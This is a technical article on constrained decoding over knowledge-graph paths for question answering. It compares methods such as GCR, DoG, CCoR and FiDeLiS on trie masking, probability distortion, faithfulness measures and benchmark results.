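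Within a triple, the program applies the mask to the model's scores before softmax. It leaves the scores of the tokens that the trie permits at that point unchanged and sets all others to minus infinity. The probabilities of the permitted tokens then add up to one, as in the last column of the table. In the published code, the trie contains each complete triple and every token suffix of it. These suffixes do no harm as long as each lookup begins with the marker that opens a triple, since only complete triples contain that marker. If the code left the marker out, the model could start halfway through a triple.

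When a triple is complete, the constraint lifts and the model comments on the triple in ordinary text, for example by noting that Grand Bahama is in the Bahamas. If the model writes the opening marker again, the constraint returns for another triple. Otherwise, the model writes its answer and stops. So the model controls the length of the chain, whereas in GCR the trie sets a maximum.

DoG uses beam search at two levels. A search over tokens produces several candidate triples at each step, and a search over triples keeps the best one, two or three chains. A chain's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its triples. The comments aren't included in this sum, but they can affect it because the probability of each triple depends on all the text before it.

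### What the model can see

Li and colleagues don't train their models. They rely on the list of triples in the prompt, so the model can read that Russell was born in Mobile before it generates any text. GCR's model relies only on what it learned in training and the tokens the mask allows.

This difference matters most at Freebase's mediator nodes, which have no names. One of GCR's paths runs from the Australian politician Anna Bligh to the node "m.0cr320w", which represents a position in government, and from there to Queensland. The identifier doesn't indicate which position it is. If a politician has held several, the model has little basis for choosing between their identifiers unless they appeared in its training data. Keeping ten beams reduces the risk of dropping the right identifier. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by removing mediator nodes and joining the two relations on either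 side into one.

Because DoG puts the graph in the prompt, the graph has to be small enough to fit. For each question, Li and colleagues first collect everything within two hops on WebQSP or four hops on CWQ. A small text-comparison model then ranks the triples by their similarity to the question, and the program keeps about 120, including any needed to keep the graph connected. DoG can therefore reach more distant facts than GCR, but only through the triples that were kept. Neither system can use a fact that is missing from its reduced graph, even if Freebase contains it.

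Both methods can use graphs other than Freebase. DoG only needs a different list in the prompt. Luo and colleagues ran their trained model with tries built from a graph of everyday knowledge and a medical graph, without retraining it.

### Paths, hops and running time

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of hops. If every entity has *E* links, there are about *E*ᴸ paths of *L* hops. With 20 links per entity, that makes 20 paths of one hop, 400 of two and 8,000 of three. The trie saves some space because paths with the same beginning share nodes.

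The tries that Luo and colleagues built for WebQSP averaged 0.4 megabytes for one hop, 0.5 for two, 2.5 for three and 7.5 for four. Building a two-hop trie from scratch took 0.28 seconds. Splitting the paths into tokens took 0.12 seconds, filling the trie took 0.10 and searching the graph took 0.013. Matching names in the question to nodes in the graph took most of the rest. A system can build tries in advance for entities that people often ask about.

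Luo and colleagues limited GCR to two hops partly to reduce computation, but also because its results on WebQSP were best with two-hop tries and got worse with three or four hops, which they attribute to noise from the extra paths. But no question in WebQSP needs more than two hops, so it is a poor test of longer paths. About a fifth of CWQ questions need three or more, and they kept the two-hop limit there too.

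On those longer CWQ questions, GCR still scored an F1 of 43.8, compared with 37.8 for RoG. A two-hop trie can't contain a three-hop route, so GCR must have found these answers another way. Some may be closer to a different entity in the question, and one of the two models may have supplied others from its parametric knowledge. The researchers suggest breaking long questions into shorter ones, each with its own small trie.

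They also compared how much computation each method needed on WebQSP, running each on a single GPU. The table below includes GNN-RAG, which retrieves paths with a graph neural network.

| Method | Use of the graph | Model calls | Seconds per question | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RAG | Retrieves paths | 1 | 1.5 | 414 |
| RoG | Retrieves paths | 2 | 2.6 | 521 |
| GCR | Constrains decoding | 2 | 3.6 | 231 |
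| Think-on-Graph | Queries step by step | 11.6 | 16.1 | 7,069 |

GCR has the shortest prompts because they don't include the graph, but it is still slower than the two retrieval methods. One of its two calls runs a beam search with ten beams, which takes more computation than an ordinary call. Increasing the beam size from 1 to 20 raised the time per question from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds.

Li and colleagues don't give times for DoG, but they acknowledge that it is slower than the same model without the constraint, because the program has to update the subgraph after every triple. When they showed the model only the current subgraph instead of the whole list, generation was even slower, because the prompt kept changing and the program couldn't reuse its earlier computations.

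### Names that span several tokens

A trie of tokens depends on how the tokenizer splits each name. The trie in the example stores "Mobile" as "Mob" and "ile". If the vocabulary also has a single token for "Mobile", the model can't use it, even though it would produce the same text. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) remove this dependence in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* by building the trie from characters. At each node, their program lists all the tokens whose characters match a path down from that node. If the permitted strings are "medical_billing" and "medical_coding", the token "medical" fits at the root and leads to a node seven characters down, where "_bill" and "_cod" both fit.

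The program uses the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which searches a text for many strings in a single pass, because checking every token at every node would be slow with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. With one model's tokenizer, preparing the lists took 30 to 67 milliseconds for 10 to 100,000 strings. Finding the permitted tokens then took 0.65 microseconds per step, compared with 5.8 for XGrammar, a widely used general tool. Xu and Bouyarmane intended the method for lists of tool names and medical codes, but it should also work for the paths around an entity, since they too are a finite list of strings.

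Their paper also shows why researchers run path constraints on their own machines. Commercial services offer constrained output but limit how many values a list can contain. OpenAI's documented limit was 1,000 in 2024, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. An entity with 32 links, each leading to an entity with 32 more, already has over 1,000 two-hop paths.

Even on a researcher's own machine, the lookups can cause delays. A simple trie program follows pointers from node to node, which suits ordinary processors better than the chips that run language models. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that such tries cause severe delays on GPUs and Google's TPUs that make them impractical for the large recommendation systems it studies.

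### Other ways to restrict the choices

Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *FiDeLiS*, restrict whole steps instead of tokens. At each hop, their program draws up a short list of links from the current entity, and a language model picks from the list. The program scores each link by how similar its relation and entity are to keywords from the question. It then adds a share of the best score among the links that could follow:

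*S*(*r*, *e*) = *S*₀(*r*, *e*) + *α* · max *S*₀(*r′*, *e′*).

A link that looks irrelevant can therefore stay on the list if what follows it looks promising. A larger *α* gives more weight to what follows.

FiDeLiS also tries to check soundness, which the token masks do not check. A language model turns the question into a statement and judges whether each new step follows from the earlier ones. The search stops when the model judges that the steps together establish the statement. These checks are only as reliable as the model that makes them. Because the whole method works through prompts, it can use models such as GPT-4 whose token scores are inaccessible.

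Luo and colleagues take their 33% figure for RoG's hallucination errors from Sui and colleagues, who count a step as invalid if it refers to a fact that isn't in the graph or if it has the wrong format. The share of invented facts could therefore be lower than 33%.

Other systems narrow the choices by entity type. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPI, a system that uses an ontology, which records the type of entity each relation starts from and the type it leads to. OPI predicts the answer's type and keeps only final hops that lead to that type. If each entity has *b* links and only *β* of them lead to the predicted type, the number of *x*-hop paths falls from about *b*ˣ to *b*ˣ⁻¹ · *β*. With 20 links, 2 of them suitable, a two-hop search considers 40 paths instead of 400.

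OPI applies this filter when it retrieves paths and doesn't mask tokens, but the same filter could remove paths from a trie before decoding. In the five-triple graph, requiring the answer to be a place would remove the path that ends at the Raiders. It would keep the path that continues to Oakland, where the team was founded, although the team's origin is irrelevant to where Russell is from. Shan and colleagues expect such cases, so they add a stage in which language models review the paths against the question. OntGQA, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, also limits its choices to types and relations the ontology allows.

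*Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2025) constrains a model that writes queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graph databases. One constraint enforces the grammar, for instance by rejecting an entity where the query needs a relation. Another gives priority to relations that occur near the entities in the question. As in GraphRAGProv, the database, not the model, computes the answer. A query can also include conditions that a single path can't express.

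## What the constraint guarantees and what it leaves free

A path constraint guarantees that every path the model finishes writing belongs to the set of allowed paths. In GCR, this set, *W*, contains paths collected from the graph, each written as a line of tokens that ends with a marker. The mask permits a token only if adding it to the text so far gives the beginning of some line in *W*, or the whole line. Since the marker appears only at the end of a line, the model can write it only after completing a path in *W*.

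1. The mask permitted *w*ₙ, so some line in *W* begins with *w*₁…*w*ₙ.
2. The end marker occurs only once in a line, as the last token, so nothing follows *w*ₙ in that line.
3. The line is therefore *w*₁…*w*ₙ itself, and the model's path is in *W*.
4. Every path in *W* came from the graph, so every step is a triple in the graph and the steps connect.

The model can't get stuck partway, because everything it is permitted to write begins some complete line, and its output can't be longer than the longest line. The guarantee fails only if there is no completed path, for example because the entity in the question has no links or a limit on output length cuts the path short. For DoG, the same argument applies one triple at a time. Each triple comes from the current subgraph, whose triples all share an entity with the question or with an earlier triple, so the finished chain is well formed.

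The constraint's guarantee does not depend on the model's weights. A model that picked permitted tokens at random would also have a membership rate of 100%. Luo and colleagues report that all of GCR's correct answers on WebQSP and CWQ came with paths in the graph. This confirms that the program works as designed, since any lower figure would have indicated a bug.

Balloccu and colleagues applied the same mask to PEARLM and to an older recommender. On the film data, PEARLM scored 0.44 on a standard measure of ranking quality and the older model scored 0.27, but both had a perfect membership rate. The rate therefore doesn't measure how well either model reasons. It is informative only without the mask, when the model could have left the graph.

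### What GCR leaves to its models

In GCR, the mask does not determine which path the model writes, which hypothesis answer it gives, or how the second model uses the ten paths and answers it receives.

The constraint leaves open which path the model chooses. If every entity has 20 links, a trie of paths up to two hops long holds 420 paths, and the mask allows all of them equally. Luo and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by removing the trained model and giving ChatGPT all the two-hop paths instead. F1 fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. All of those paths were in the graph, so invalid paths cannot explain the drop.

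The model can also choose a path that has little to do with the question. When asked which electorate Anna Bligh represents, GCR wrote a path from her to Queensland and answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. The mask requires the model to write a path, so it must choose one even when none is suitable, as can happen when the graph lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

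To assess the quality of the paths, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to grade how coherently each one connected the question to the answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.9, just below the grade for "mostly coherent with minor assumptions or weak steps". This is evidence about soundness, which the proof doesn't cover, but it depends on the judgement of another language model.

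The mask is off by the time the model writes its hypothesis answer, so the model could write a path that ends in Mobile and then answer "Tampa".

Although the model writes the path before the answer, the answer can affect which paths survive, because beam search ranks each path together with its answer. A path moves up the ranking if the model gives a very high probability to the answer that follows it.

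The second model gives the final answer and can accept, combine or ignore the ten pairs. Its contribution is large. On CWQ, the hypothesis answers alone had a precision of 32.8 and a recall of 64.3. With ChatGPT as the second model, precision rose to 61.1 and recall to 66.6, so ChatGPT mainly removed wrong answers. It may have done this by judging which paths fitted the question, but it may also have recognised some of the right answers, since ChatGPT without any graph gave a correct answer to 34.7% of CWQ questions and 59.3% of WebQSP questions. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

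### Whether the answer could come before the path

GCR's training on shortest paths to known answers could teach a model to guess the answer first and then find a route to it. The training raises the sum

log *P*(*w* | *q*) + log *P*(*a* | *q*, *w*),

where *w* is the path and *a* is the answer. The first term rewards the model for predicting a path that someone chose because it ends at the answer. With neither the graph nor the mask to help it during training, the model can predict the last entity only by recalling it or guessing it. A model that already has the answer in mind will find the whole path easier to predict, including the relations that lead there.

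Under the constraint, such a model might select "Mobile" as its answer as soon as it has processed the question about JaMarcus Russell. It would then give higher probability to relations that lead to Mobile, and the mask would limit it to paths that exist in the graph. Its output would look the same as that of a model that found the answer by following the links. The path from Niall Ferguson to his wife through their child is consistent with this explanation, but a model could also have learned that pattern of relations in training, without learning her name, and applied it here.

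Some evidence suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, answered only 26.2% of WebQSP questions correctly by itself. After Luo and colleagues trained it to write paths for GCR, with ChatGPT giving the final answers, the system got 87.5%. ChatGPT must have been able to answer some of the questions without the paths, and the small model may have learned some facts in training. Still, a model that got so few answers right by itself is unlikely to have started from the right answer most of the time. It probably learned which relations suit which questions and relied on the mask for the entities.

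Experiments could test whether larger models guess the answer before writing the path. If a model does, its answer should tend to stay the same when researchers alter the path, and they might be able to detect the answer inside the model before it writes the first relation.

### Computing the answer from the path

Some systems avoid a separate, freely written answer. PEARLM, for example, recommends the last entity in its path, so it cannot recommend one film and give a path to another. Balloccu and colleagues contrast this with older recommenders that chose a film first and then looked for a path to justify it. Those explanations often had little to do with how the system had made its choice. But PEARLM's training paths all end at products that the user has already interacted with, so it too could select a film early and then generate a path to it.

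Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to make answers follow from the reasoning, without requiring a knowledge graph. A language model translates the question into a program or a set of logical statements, and an external solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs them to get the answer. The solver has no other source of knowledge, so the answer has to come from the written steps.

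Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to knowledge graphs. Their system, CCoR, doesn't mask tokens. It builds a chain of relations one at a time and leaves the entities between them as unknowns in a database query. At each step:

- The program looks up which relations in the graph can extend the chain.
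- A language model scores them for how well they suit the question, how well they fit the chain so far, and how likely they are to lead towards the answer. The program keeps the best three.
- The program stores the alternatives so that it can return to them later.
- The model decides whether to extend the chain, go back, stop, or deal with a further condition in the question.

When the main chain is complete, the program runs it as a query and gets a set of candidate answers. If the question sets another condition, the model builds a second chain for it, and the program keeps only the candidates that satisfy both. One CWQ question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the basketball player Nate Robinson played for. The main chain returned eight teams, and a second chain for the fight song narrowed them to the correct answer, Washington Huskies football. CCoR used six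 model calls, while Think-on-Graph, the step-by-step agent, used 32 and answered "University of Washington".

A query returns every entity its relations lead to, which can expose a faulty chain of relations. For example, a query for the parents of Niall Ferguson's children could return Ferguson as well as his wife, whereas GCR's output contained only the path to his wife, the correct answer.

#### Measuring where the answers came from

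CCoR doesn't always get its answers from the graph. If it can't build a chain for the extra condition, the language model filters the candidates using its own knowledge. If it can't build the main chain, the model answers without the graph. Liu, Zhou and Wang measure this with the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR), which gives each question a weight: 1 if the answer came entirely from queries, 0.5 if queries produced only intermediate results and the model did the rest, and 0 if the answer came from the model's memory. The average over *N* questions is

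KGR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*(*a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the source of the answer to question *i* and *w*(*a*ᵢ) is its weight. They then define Faithful-F1 as KGR × F1. These are their results with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, all in percentages. Plan-on-Graph is an agent that can revise its search plan.

| Method | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP KGR | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | CWQ KGR | CWQ Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
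| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

KGR indicates how much a system's answers rely on the graph rather than the model's memory, which F1 does not measure. On CWQ, Plan-on-Graph's F1 is only 7 points higher than that of a model with no graph, and its KGR of 37.1 suggests that many of its answers came from memory. CCoR does much better, but its KGR of 69.1 still means that the model's own knowledge helped determine the answers to between 31% and 62% of the questions, depending on how many of them got half weight.

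KGR also depends on how well the model builds queries. On 500 CWQ questions with extra conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised KGR from 61.9 to 77.3, while F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1. When Liu, Zhou and Wang removed the chains for extra conditions, KGR on the full CWQ test fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0. Part of the fall in KGR follows from its definition, because the model then had to do the filtering, and questions with extra conditions could get at most half weight.

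Faithful-F1 is the product of two averages, KGR and F1, so it doesn't show whether the questions answered from the graph are the ones answered correctly. If a system answers half its questions from the graph and gets them all wrong, and answers the other half from memory and gets them all right, its KGR and F1 are both 50%. Its Faithful-F1 is then 25%, even though none of its correct answers came from the graph. Multiplying the weight by the F1 for each question before averaging would give zero. Both measures also give full credit to a query with unsuitable relations, so they don't assess soundness.

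#### Why the choice of path remains unexplained

For answers that come entirely from a query, CCoR provides good evidence that the last stage is causally faithful, because a database computed the answer from the chain. The database can guarantee that a chain leads to "Washington Huskies football", for example, but a record of the query doesn't show why the language model picked those relations over all the others. A score for how likely a relation is to lead towards the answer could reflect an understanding of the question or a guess at the answer. The same is true of PEARLM's choice of links and of the translation into a program in Faithful Chain-of-Thought.

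### How masking shifts probabilities

Masking also affects which of the permitted paths a model chooses. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting a path with relation A and 0.4 to starting with relation B. The graph permits only one entity after each relation. The model gives the entity after A a probability of 0.01, because it puts most of the probability on a different entity, and it gives the entity after B a probability of 0.9.

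If the model wrote freely, it would produce the valid path through A with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the valid path through B with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Conditioning on validity means discarding the invalid paths, after which the path through B would make up 0.36/0.366, or about 98%, of those that remained.

A program that masks and rescales at each step gives a very different result. Both relations are permitted, so it picks A 60% of the time. Only one entity is then permitted, so the program raises that entity's probability from 0.01 to 1. The entity's low original probability doesn't affect how often the program picks A, because it picks the relation before it reaches the entity.

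The goal in *AdapTrack* (2025) is for a constraint to keep the probability ratio of any two valid outputs the same as in the original model. Here that ratio is 1 to 60, and masking changes it to 3 to 2. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the permitted outputs are strings of five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 can continue only with 0s. This leaves 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time. In a graph, masking can likewise favor a relation that leads to one entity over a relation that leads to sixteen.

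The size of the effect depends on how much probability the mask removes. If *α*ₜ is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step *t*, the masked probability of a complete path is

*P*_masked(*w*) = *P*(*w*) / ∏ₜ *α*ₜ.

This is 0.006/0.01 = 0.6 for the path through A and 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for the path through B. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that the distortion can build up when *α* is small at many steps. When only one token is permitted, *α* is the model's probability for that token, so the constraint most favors paths whose forced tokens had the lowest probability under the model. Many tokens in graph paths are forced, including most of the later tokens in a long name.

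An exact method has to look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the correct probability for the next token *v* after a text *y*:

*P*(*v* | *y*, valid) = *P*(*v* | *y*) · *h*(*yv*) / *h*(*y*).

Here *h* is the survival probability, the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely from a given point. In the example, *h* is 0.366 at the start, 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The correct probability of A is therefore 0.6 × 0.01/0.366, or 1.6%. Ordinary masking checks only whether *h* is zero.

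#### Beam search and unscaled scores

The effect also depends on how the program searches. The table compares five procedures on the same two paths.

| Procedure | Path through A | Path through B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, conditioned on validity | 1.6% | 98.4% | nearly always B |
| Sampling, masked and rescaled | 60% | 40% | usually A |
| Greedy decoding with a mask | 0.6 at the first step | 0.4 at the first step | A |
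| Beam of two, rescaled scores | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Beam of two, unscaled scores | 0.006 | 0.36 | B |

Unscaled scores are the model's original probabilities, so they preserve the relative probabilities of the valid paths. GCR's published formula uses unscaled scores, so with ten beams it would choose B here. But if more than ten partial paths look promising, the program could drop a path like the one through B before reaching the entity that would have put it ahead.

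*GrammarRL* (2026) describes exact conditioning as generally impractical, because the program would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. That is true of a grammar for computer code, which allows an enormous number of outputs. With a trie of only 420 paths, a program could calculate the model's probability for every path and divide each by the total, though this would take more computation than a beam search of width ten.

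#### Remedies from grammar-constrained generation

The simplest way to get the right proportions is to let the model write freely and reject invalid outputs. In the example, this would take fewer than three attempts on average, but it could take thousands if the model rarely produced a valid path. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a choice between excessive computation and severe distortion, and proposes a method that accepts some distortion to save time.

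*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with grammar-aligned decoding, which learns from its earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates each partial output's survival probability, the chance that the unconstrained model would complete it validly (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the first sample goes through A. ASAp finds that only 0.01 of the probability after A is valid and reduces A's weight to 0.006. If it provisionally treats everything after B as valid, B keeps its weight of 0.4, and the next sample will go through B about 98.5% of the time. With more samples, the estimates approach the correct values.

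*TreeCoder* (2025) describes sequential Monte Carlo as keeping a population of constrained hypotheses, or partial outputs, and periodically resampling it. With 1,000 partial paths, about 600 would start with A and 400 with B. At the next step, the program weights each path by the share of probability that the mask permits, which is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, so the total weights are 6 for A and 360 for B. It then draws a new population of 1,000 in proportion to these weights, and about 16 go through A and 984 through B. A third method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from a complete valid output and repeatedly rewrites part of it, so that over time the outputs occur in the right proportions.

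These remedies make the choice of path reflect the model's original probabilities more accurately, but they don't necessarily lead to a better path. In the earlier example with five triples, the model favoured the correct relation, birthplace, but gave Tampa a higher probability than Mobile. This put the path to Mobile behind the path to the Raiders unless the program rescaled the scores. Exact conditioning would therefore have favoured the Raiders, because it would have counted the factual error against the correct relation. The graph is meant to correct such errors, so keeping the model's original proportions can be the wrong goal.

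### When masking can lower accuracy

Researchers have often blamed constrained decoding for making models reason less well. In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a group from Télécom Paris and Nokia Bell Labs, proved that under certain conditions it cannot lower accuracy. They hold the prompt *x* and the reasoning trace *R* fixed and apply the mask only to the answer. Let *Y*\* be the correct answer, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* along that answer. If the mask permits *Y*\*, then

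*P*_masked(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) = *P*(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) / ∏ₜ *Z*ₜ ≥ *P*(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*).

Each *Z*ₜ is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. The probability rises if, at any step on the way to the correct answer, the mask removes a token the model might have written.

The same formula describes the distortion, and the two results are compatible because masking raises the probability of every permitted output it affects, right or wrong. Suppose the path through B in the earlier example is the correct output. Masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, as the theorem requires, but also raises the probability of the wrong output through A from 0.006 to 0.60. Conditioning on validity would have raised accuracy to 98%.

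The theorem concerns the average accuracy of random samples. It also holds for greedy decoding, because a correct token that was already the most probable stays the most probable when the mask removes other tokens. It doesn't always hold for beam search. When the mask removes an invalid candidate from the beam, the candidate that replaces it may be valid but wrong, and may finish with a higher score than the correct answer.

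GCR differs from the theorem's setting in another way too. The theorem assumes a fixed trace and a constrained answer, whereas GCR constrains the trace and leaves the answer free. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues discuss constraints on reasoning separately. They consider pairs of a reasoning trace and an answer, and distinguish three cases:

- **Total exclusion.** The constraint rules out every pair that contains the correct answer and a trace leading to it. Accuracy falls to zero.
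- **Oracle constraint.** The constraint permits only such pairs. Accuracy is perfect.
- **Partial retention.** The constraint permits some correct pairs and excludes others, and it also permits some incorrect pairs. Accuracy can go either way.

When a constraint keeps only part of the probability on correct and incorrect pairs, accuracy can rise or fall, depending on how much it removes from each. Suppose a model is right half the time, so each group starts with a probability of 0.5. If the constraint leaves a probability of 0.3 on correct pairs and 0.1 on incorrect ones, accuracy among the remaining pairs is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If it leaves 0.1 on correct pairs and 0.4 on incorrect ones, accuracy falls to 20%. These amounts depend on the model and the question, so they can't be determined from the constraint's rule alone.

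The list omits a constraint that keeps every correct pair and removes only incorrect ones. By the same argument as in the theorem, such a constraint could not lower the accuracy of random samples. Graph constraints are rarely of this kind, because in this analysis a pair is correct if its trace leads to the right answer, even if the trace is false. For example, the unconstrained run that gave Tampa as Russell's birthplace and then answered "Mobile, Alabama" counts as correct, but the mask removes it. This is desirable for anyone who wants true steps, but a constraint can improve the paths while removing some of the ways the model reached the right answer.

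#### What the experiments tested

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also tested eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, comparing constraints on the format of the answer, on which answers are valid, and on the reasoning. The clearest gains came from ruling out invalid answers. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of four names. Adding a requirement that the answer have exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. Another model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then answered "oya". The constraint corrected this copying error, and the model answered "oyaa".

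In another experiment, researchers asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only alternatives such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". The accuracy of four models fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, even though each permitted word was clearly positive or negative. The theorem doesn't apply here because the mask excluded the correct label. Graph constraints may similarly reduce accuracy when the graph uses an unfamiliar name for an entity or relation.

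In one test of a constraint on reasoning, models had to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this changed the scores of seven models by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On harder problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, three models gained between 1 and 2.4 points, while a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller changes may be noise. The mixed results are what we would expect from partial retention, but a fixed opening sentence restricts reasoning far less than a graph that controls every entity and relation in the path.

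## Experiments that switch the constraint off

A path constraint changes a model's output only when the model would otherwise have left the graph. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often ordinary chains of thought leave the graph. They gave six language models 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set of questions about Freebase. All the questions needed at least two hops. The prompt included five worked examples in a structured format, which helped a program match each step to a triple. The table gives F1 scores for the answers and the chains, as percentages.

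| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ chains | GrailQA answers | GrailQA chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

On average, the answers scored 15.8 points higher than the chains on CWQ and 16.4 points higher on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues report that this gap grows with model size, but the pattern is clear only on GrailQA. On CWQ, ChatGPT's gap was slightly smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's, and Vicuna's gap of 28.6 points raised the average.

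Dividing the chain score by the answer score leads to a different conclusion than subtracting one from the other. A chain counts as faithful only if its answer is correct, so the ratio roughly estimates the share of correct answers that came with a valid chain. For ChatGPT this is about 74% on CWQ and 18% on GrailQA, the highest of the six models on both sets. So the results don't show that larger models write valid chains for a smaller share of their correct answers.

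The matching program also missed some faithful chains. Two human experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. They agreed with 95% of the program's "faithful" labels, but the program found only 84% of the chains they considered faithful. Correcting for both errors would raise ChatGPT's chain score from 37 to about 42 and shrink its gap from 13 points to about 8. The check covered only CWQ, so matching errors could also account for some of the very low scores on GrailQA.

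Most of the failures were factual errors. The models were better at recognising valid paths than at writing them. Given a question, its answer and a path, but no worked examples, the models correctly judged whether the path was valid 75% to 93% of the time.

The 33% error rate that Sui and colleagues found for RoG is a poor estimate of how often RoG's explanations are false. It includes formatting errors, and the steps they checked appear to be those in RoG's plans rather than those in the chains that readers see. A plan with an invalid relation retrieves nothing, so it deprives the system of evidence but doesn't show the reader a false fact.

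### GCR without its mask

Luo and colleagues ran GCR with and without the mask, using the same trained Llama model to write the paths. They measured the share of correctly answered questions for which the path was in the graph. On CWQ, this share fell from 100% with the mask to 48.1% without it, while Hit barely changed. On WebQSP, both fell substantially. They conclude that the mask prevents false reasoning and can also improve accuracy by giving the model fewer paths to search.

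The 48.1% leaves out every question that the system got wrong. In the main experiment, GCR with ChatGPT scored a Hit of 72.7 on CWQ. If the score was similar here, the results without the mask break down roughly as follows:

- 35% of all questions had a correct answer and a path in the graph.
- 38% had a correct answer and a path outside the graph.
- 27% had a wrong answer, and the measure ignores their paths.

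Depending on the last group, the share of all questions with a path in the graph could be anywhere from 35% to 62%.

More than half of the paths that accompanied correct answers were not in the graph, so the model often reached a correct answer without a path made entirely of real steps. Counting only correct answers makes this result more informative about the path's role. If the model always took its answer from the path, most paths with false steps would lead to wrong answers and drop out of the count, and nearly all the remaining paths would be real.

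The model may still have used those paths to reach its answers. Many routes in Freebase pass through mediator nodes, and without the mask the model has to write identifiers such as "m.0cr320w" from memory. One wrong character takes the path off the graph, even if the relations and the final entity are correct, and the model could still copy its answer from the end of such a path. A path also fails the check if it contains a true fact that Freebase lacks. The run on JaMarcus Russell is a clearer case of a mismatch between path and answer, because "Mobile" appears nowhere in the path. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the off-graph paths had this kind of mismatch.

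Hit on CWQ could also have stayed stable because the mask corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. The mask can certainly cause some errors, because the trie stops at two hops and about a fifth of CWQ questions need three or more. Without the mask, the model can write a longer path. WebQSP has no questions that need more than two hops, which may be why the mask's benefit shows up there. Comparing each question's result with and without the mask would test this explanation.

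The mask can also do harm when the graph lacks the answer. One question was who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph didn't include the actor, William Roache, and the constrained model answered "Ken Barlow". The model could write any name after the path, but the path contained nothing that helped it answer.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude from the CWQ result that path membership and answer accuracy measure different properties. A system can greatly improve one without changing the other.

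### What GCR's other tests add

Luo and colleagues also kept the mask and changed the model that writes the paths. The table gives the scores on WebQSP with ChatGPT as the second model.

| Path-writing model | Preparation | Hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 38.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 33.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Worked examples in the prompt | 41.1 | 13.1 |
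| Qwen2-0.5B | Trained on paths | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Trained on paths | 89.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Trained on paths | 92.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on paths | 92.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on paths | 92.7 | 73.1 |

All these models could write only paths that were in the graph, so whether a path is in the graph can't explain why the worst trained model scored more than 45 points higher than the best untrained one. A trained model with half a billion parameters did far better than an untrained one with 70 billion.

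Without any graph, ChatGPT had a Hit of 59.3 on WebQSP. When the untrained models gave it real but badly chosen paths, it scored between 28 and 41. The paths probably made it miss answers it could have given unaided, although the prompts also differed, which may explain part of the drop. This is still good evidence that what the first model writes affects the final answer.

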